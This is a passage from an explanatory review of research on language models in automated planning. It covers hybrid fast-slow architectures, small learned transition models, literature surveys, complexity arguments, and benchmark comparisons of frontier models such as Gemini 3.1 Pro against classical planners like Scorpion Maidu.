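### Letting the language model try again

Plan-SOFAI discards a fast plan once it is rejected. Later versions send the language model a list of its mistakes and ask for another attempt. They were tested on graph colouring instead of planning. In graph colouring, the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. A program can easily check the answer, as it can with a plan.

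In *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring*, Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues (2024) paired the language model Mistral-7B with a symbolic solver. Mistral got up to five rounds of feedback before the solver took over. On graphs with a solution, the pair outperformed the solver alone only when the graphs had 20 points, solving 7.3% against the solver's 5%. Neither solved any graphs with 50 points.

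The large gains came from graphs with no solution. At 50 points, the combined system answered 53.9% of these correctly and the symbolic solver 0%. But the solver has to rule out every colouring within 200 seconds, while Mistral can answer that the task is impossible without doing so. A program that always gave that answer would score 100% on this set. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They also count a problem as solved if the combined system succeeded in any of three runs.

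*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) presents SOFAI-LM, which combines a fast language model with a slow reasoning model and has no symbolic solver. The reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. In the main tests, the fast model was IBM's Granite 3.3 and the slow one was a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 8 billion parameters.

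| Task | SOFAI-LM | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs of 25 points | 42% | 2% |
| Debugging Python | 70% | 37% |
| Debugging C++ | 73% | 40% |

Granite had up to 15 attempts, and a program reported the errors after each one. The reasoning model on its own got no such feedback, so the table is better evidence of the value of a checker than of how the two models compare. In debugging, the feedback even included a failing case from the tests used for the final score.

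Showing the reasoning model Granite's failed attempts helped with debugging but hurt with colouring, which matters for designing such a handover. The researchers suggest that a bug usually needs a local repair, while a bad colouring may need a fresh start. A faulty plan could need either. A wrong festival date affects one day of a trip, but a wrong first move in Blocksworld can spoil everything after it. SOFAI-LM's experiments include no planning problems that would show whether seeing failed attempts helps with planning.

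### A small model trained from scratch

In the dissertation abstract, Pallagani (2026) describes training a compact model on planning from the start as an alternative to adapting one that learned from text or code. Pallagani and Srivastava argued for this in a 2024 workshop paper, *The Case for Developing a Foundation Model for Planning-like Tasks from Scratch*, which Pallagani lists in *Resources*. Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) published the results in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*.

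Plansformer writes one action after another without keeping an explicit record of the state, so it can lose track of where things are. Gupta and colleagues train their model to predict the next state instead. A program first turns the current state and the goal into a list of numbers, *φ*, which counts patterns in how objects relate to each other. The list has the same length for 5 blocks or 50 and ignores their names, so the renaming problem cannot arise. The model *f* then predicts how the numbers should change:

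*φ̂*(next state) = *φ*(current state) + *f*(*φ*(current state), *φ*(goal))

Next, a symbolic program uses the PDDL rules to list every state that a legal action could reach. It picks the state closest to the prediction, takes the action that leads to it, and repeats the process. Every step is therefore legal, and the system can fail only by running out of steps before it reaches the goal.

Gupta and colleagues trained two kinds of model on small problems and tested them on larger ones. One was a neural network with 1.1 to 2.1 million parameters, about a hundredth of Plansformer's size, and the other was a collection of decision trees. The table gives the share of larger problems the models solved when they predicted changes, as in the formula.

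| Domain | Training problems | Larger test problems | Plansformer | Small network | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 9, with 4–7 blocks | 20, with 9–17 blocks | 0% | 15% | 50% |
| VisitAll (visit every cell of a grid) | 207, with up to 16 cells | 219, with 24–121 cells | 0% | 72% | 100% |
| Logistics | 12, with 1–5 goals | 18, with 7–15 goals | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Plansformer had trained on only one of these domains, Blocksworld, so its zeros in the other domains mean little. The decision trees did best, so the results support this way of representing problems more than they support small neural networks. When the researchers replaced the pattern counts with a fixed slot for each object, the trees fell to 0% in Blocksworld and 16% in VisitAll, even though the symbolic program kept every step legal.

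The method has clear limits. In Gripper, a larger transformer from another group solved 79% of the bigger problems, more than any of the compact models. Looking one step ahead was not enough in Logistics, where a package may need a truck, a plane and another truck. Fast Downward solved 26% of the Logistics problems within a minute. Gupta and colleagues also train a separate model for each domain and give it that domain's rules, so their experiments do not test planning in an unseen domain, which both language models failed completely in the 2023 test.

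## The review of 126 papers and its claim that language models cannot replace planners

The failures in unseen domains became part of a broader argument in 2024, when Pallagani and colleagues, with Sheth as last author, reviewed 126 papers on language models in planning. Twelve of the papers were from 2022 and 114 from 2023. The team searched academic databases for phrases such as "LLMs in Planning" and "LLMs + Robotics". Peer-reviewed conferences had accepted 55, and the other 71 were under review or on the preprint server arXiv.

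The authors split the papers into four sets of about 30. One author sorted each set by hand, and then the whole group checked the result. A paper could count under as many as three uses, so the numbers below add up to 139.

| Use | What the language model does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Writes the plan itself | 53 |
| Language translation | Converts between ordinary language and a planning language such as PDDL | 23 |
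| Interactive planning | Revises a plan after feedback from people, programs or the environment | 21 |
| Model construction | Builds or repairs the description of the domain | 17 |
| Heuristics optimization | Improves existing plans or guides a planner's search | 8 |
| Tool integration | Coordinates planners and other tools | 8 |
| Brain-inspired planning | Works within a design modelled on human thinking | 5 |
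| Multi-agent planning | Helps several agents coordinate | 4 |

Plan generation was the most common use of language models in the 126 papers and, according to the review, the one with the clearest failures. Prompted models had modest success, and fine-tuned models such as CodeT5 worked well only in domains they had trained on. The evidence on fine-tuning came largely from experiments by the authors' own group. The review saw more promise in combinations such as LLM+P, in which GPT-4 translates a request into PDDL, a classical planner finds the plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan into ordinary language. The review did not pool the papers' results, so its counts show what researchers were trying but not how well it worked.

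The review's conclusion mixes a finding that language models of the time failed to produce precise plans, a theoretical argument that they run too briefly to match symbolic planners on the hardest problems, and a recommendation to combine the two kinds of system. A better model could overturn the finding, but no amount of training could overturn a valid argument about running time. The review obscures this difference by calling the replacement of planners "not yet realizable".

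### The argument from running time

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*². Language models do this when they answer directly, because each pass through the network compares every token with the others, which takes time proportional to about *n*². *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) draws the same contrast as the review, arguing that a model that writes a plan directly has to search the possibilities implicitly, which is often infeasible in a single polynomial-time pass.

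Planning can require far more work. A problem with 50 facts that may each be true or false has up to 2⁵⁰ states, about a million billion. In general, deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Joseph Culberson proved this for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in a paper that *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) cites. Complexity theorists generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems. If they are right, any system restricted to polynomial time must fail on some of them.

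The Tower of Hanoi is a simpler example that doesn't need this assumption. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Even at one token per move, a model with a budget of 65,536 tokens could write out the solution for 16 disks but not for 17.

So the argument is sound for worst cases, but it doesn't show how large or how common the impossible problems are. Many standard planning domains are easy if any valid plan will do. In Blocksworld, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the required towers, using at most four actions per block. In 1996, John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux published a method that finds near-optimal Blocksworld plans in linear time, which Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati cite in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024). Complexity therefore cannot explain why the models of 2023 failed at Blocksworld. Pallagani and colleagues concede part of this, writing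 that average cases are usually easier and that language models could save substantial time on them.

Long reasoning weakens the premise about running time. A reasoning model may write *m* tokens before it answers, and each new token comes from another pass that can use everything written so far. The total work then grows roughly with (*n* + *m*)². This is still polynomial if *m* has a fixed or polynomial limit, but without a limit the premise fails. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a theoretical result implying that language models are Turing-complete, meaning that they could carry out any computation with enough time and memory. But commercial models do have limits, and they may not use the tokens available to them well. The same paper recounts a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning models' success fell to nearly zero beyond a certain level of complexity,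 and the models did not reason for longer on these harder problems.

Symbolic planners face the same worst cases, and in practice they run with limited time and memory. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) compares 19 established heuristics on 720 competition problems, and the best solved only 352. Some failed runs hit the time limit and others ran out of memory. The practical question is therefore which system solves more problems within realistic limits on time and memory, and answering it requires experiments.

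### Frontier models against the best planners

Much of the evidence for the early failures came from Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, who released the PlanBench test problems in 2023. They found that language models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the names of actions and objects were meaningless. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) summarises later results from Valmeekam's group. Reasoning models improved markedly but stayed unreliable on larger problems and disguised ones, and OpenAI's o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems as unsolvable.

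The strongest newer models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) compared models with classical planners on 45 newly generated problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems were also much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld compared with at most five. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

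The table compares Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for valid plans of any length, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the last column, random strings replaced all the names. This affects only the language model.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
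| Floortile (painting a floor pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (lifts and passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total of 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** |

With one attempt per problem, a lead of 11 is too small to rank the top two with confidence. But a model that solves 245 of these problems can produce precise plans, so the review's finding no longer holds for the best models. Models improved quickly, with GPT-3.5 solving none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solving 20 and GPT-5 solving 205, one more than LAMA, a common baseline planner.

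Obscuring the names lowered the other models' totals more. GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training data. It never identified the other four domains, but its total on them fell only from 141 to 134.

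Several of the models' valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps in Miconic. Miconic also shows that language models can fail where the complexity argument does not apply. Delivering passengers one at a time always works, and all three classical planners solved all 45 problems, but Gemini missed nine. The largest problems involve hundreds of passengers, so the difficulty may be keeping track of a very long but simple plan. Sokoban requires more search, and Gemini was also behind there.

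The language models needed far more computing power than the planners, which ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. They tested only whether plans were valid, and they write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal.

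Corrêa and colleagues' comparison stops at Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later tests use other problems and often weaker models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan. When the systems acted step by step, and one impermissible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. Acting step by step was no harder in principle, because an agent could read the task, make a full plan and then carry it out. The agents did worse because they changed the world far more often than they checked its state. They also recognised unsolvable tasks less than 10% of the time.

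Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all names replaced, although the problems' structure and shortest solutions stayed the same. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 65,000 reasoning tokens on obscured problems. Their result also limits what complexity theory can predict here, since the theory measures a problem's structure and a language model may fail because of the words used to describe the problem.

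### Checking a step and surveying the possibilities

A total score can hide different skills. In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed the answers of open-weight models from three families to 1,040 questions about planning. Their statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing and estimates hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. Two abilities explained the patterns best:

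- Operational reasoning is the ability to judge whether an action is allowed now and what it would change.
- Structural enumeration is the ability to work out which states are reachable at all, and which facts must become true in every valid plan. To put block B on block A, for example, the hand must at some point hold B.

In their model, a correct answer requires both:

P(correct) = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

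Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the language model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts each difference between ability and difficulty into a number between 0 and 1. If the two factors are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of success is 27%. Raising the first factor to 1 would increase that chance only to 30%.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely changed structural enumeration. Versions of the analysis with three or four abilities predicted unseen answers slightly better, but Huang and colleagues judged the gain too small to justify the extra complexity.

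They also tested the explanation directly. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 56.9% of questions about reachable states using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 70.0% when given a complete, verified list of those states. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its score dropped to 35.4%, mostly because the program misdescribed the problem or listed the states incorrectly. The final answer was right whenever the program's list was right.

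The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same weakness. Those models may have overcome it, or they may be solving problems that need little enumeration. Gemini, for example, often solved Blocksworld problems by first putting every block on the table. For smaller models, the results support handing the search to another program, provided that program is given a correct description of the problem.

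### What a symbolic planner still adds

Corrêa and colleagues' table supports combining methods, because Gemini and Scorpion Maidu excelled in different domains. A user who ran both on every problem and kept any plan that VAL accepted would have solved at least 279 of the 360 problems, which is the sum of the better score in each domain. This requires a validator and the willingness to run both, but no deep integration.

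Most hybrids connect the two parts more closely. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a request in ordinary words into a PDDL domain and problem, and a symbolic planner looks for a plan. A coordinating model reads the error reports and chooses a specialised agent to repair the PDDL, for up to four rounds. Another agent translates the final plan into English. A 2026 revision added GPT-5.4. The table shows success rates on four PlanBench tasks and on Google's Natural Plan, which tests scheduling and trip planning.

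| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with PDDL agents | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with PDDL agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld, disguised | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, disguised | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
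| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored much higher on PlanBench with a planner, while Gemini 3 Flash was already near the maximum without one. But GPT-5.4's scores without a planner are strangely low. It averaged about 28% on the four tasks, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, also without help. GPT-5.4 may have reasoned less before answering, in which case more reasoning might have closed much of the gap without a planner.

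The scoring is another reason for doubt. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer matched a reference plan, and its results for one set of meeting plans varied by 12 percentage points between runs. This method could also favour the hybrid if a symbolic planner produced the reference plans. In trip planning, the reference answers count a travel day as time in both cities, and La Malfa and colleagues partly blame this convention for the low scores of OpenAI's models.

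On Sokoban puzzles with long corridors, the hybrid raised GPT-5's score from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. A model that can solve a puzzle directly may do worse if it first has to describe the puzzle in PDDL. Whether to combine language models with planners therefore depends on the model and the task.

In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) make a different case for hybrids, based on reliability and efficiency. The four researchers, all at IBM, accept that GPT-5 comes close to a strong planner, but object that a language model solves every problem from scratch. They propose using it once to build a planner that people can then test, maintain and run with little compute. The model could write code that lists legal actions and recognises the goal, leaving the search to a standard algorithm.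 It could also write PDDL for an existing planner, or a program that solves a whole family of problems by a fixed strategy. For example, a few lines of code can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, even though no model could write out the moves for a large tower.

*GenePlan*, by Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), supports this approach. The planners that GPT-4o wrote for eight domains averaged 0.91 on a measure of plan quality, compared with 0.93 for the best symbolic planners and 0.64 for a model prompted to reason its way to each plan. Writing a planner cost an average of $1.82 per domain, or less than a fifth of a cent per problem if it is used on 1,000 problems. The finished planners took about half a second per problem. In the 720-problem test of heuristics, the best heuristic evolved by a language model solved 368 problems, while the best established heuristic solved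 352. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics from a language model with proofs that they never overestimate the remaining cost, so a suitable search algorithm can guarantee the best plan.

Katz and colleagues also list remaining problems. Someone still has to choose which facts describe the world, and current models do this poorly. Most systems that write PDDL check its syntax but rarely catch a missing precondition. In applications such as sending payments, an agent may have to try an action to learn whether it is possible. Jendrik Seipp, one of the three researchers who found that Gemini could beat the planners, favours a similar division of labour. In a talk abstract for ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Seipp writes that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice" and recommends having it build planners.

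Researchers had begun moving in this direction earlier. *Revisiting LLMs in Planning from Literature Review* (Pallagani, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), an update that Sheth did not co-author, added 47 papers that had appeared by September 2024. According to the project's website, AI4Society's *Taxonomy On Incorporating Large Language Models in Planning*, the share of papers rose in two of the eight categories, model construction and tool integration, and fell in the other six. Plan generation remained the largest category, and two new ones appeared: breaking goals into parts and replanning when circumstances change. A survey by Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu (2025), *LLMs as Planning Formalizers*, covers nearly 80 works, more than 50 of which use language models to write planning descriptions.

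AI4Society interprets the shift as growing recognition that language models have fundamental difficulty planning on their own. Paper counts are weak evidence for that, since researchers also follow fashion and funding. The update's cutoff fell in the month OpenAI released o1-preview, so the shift began before researchers could respond to models that plan as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.
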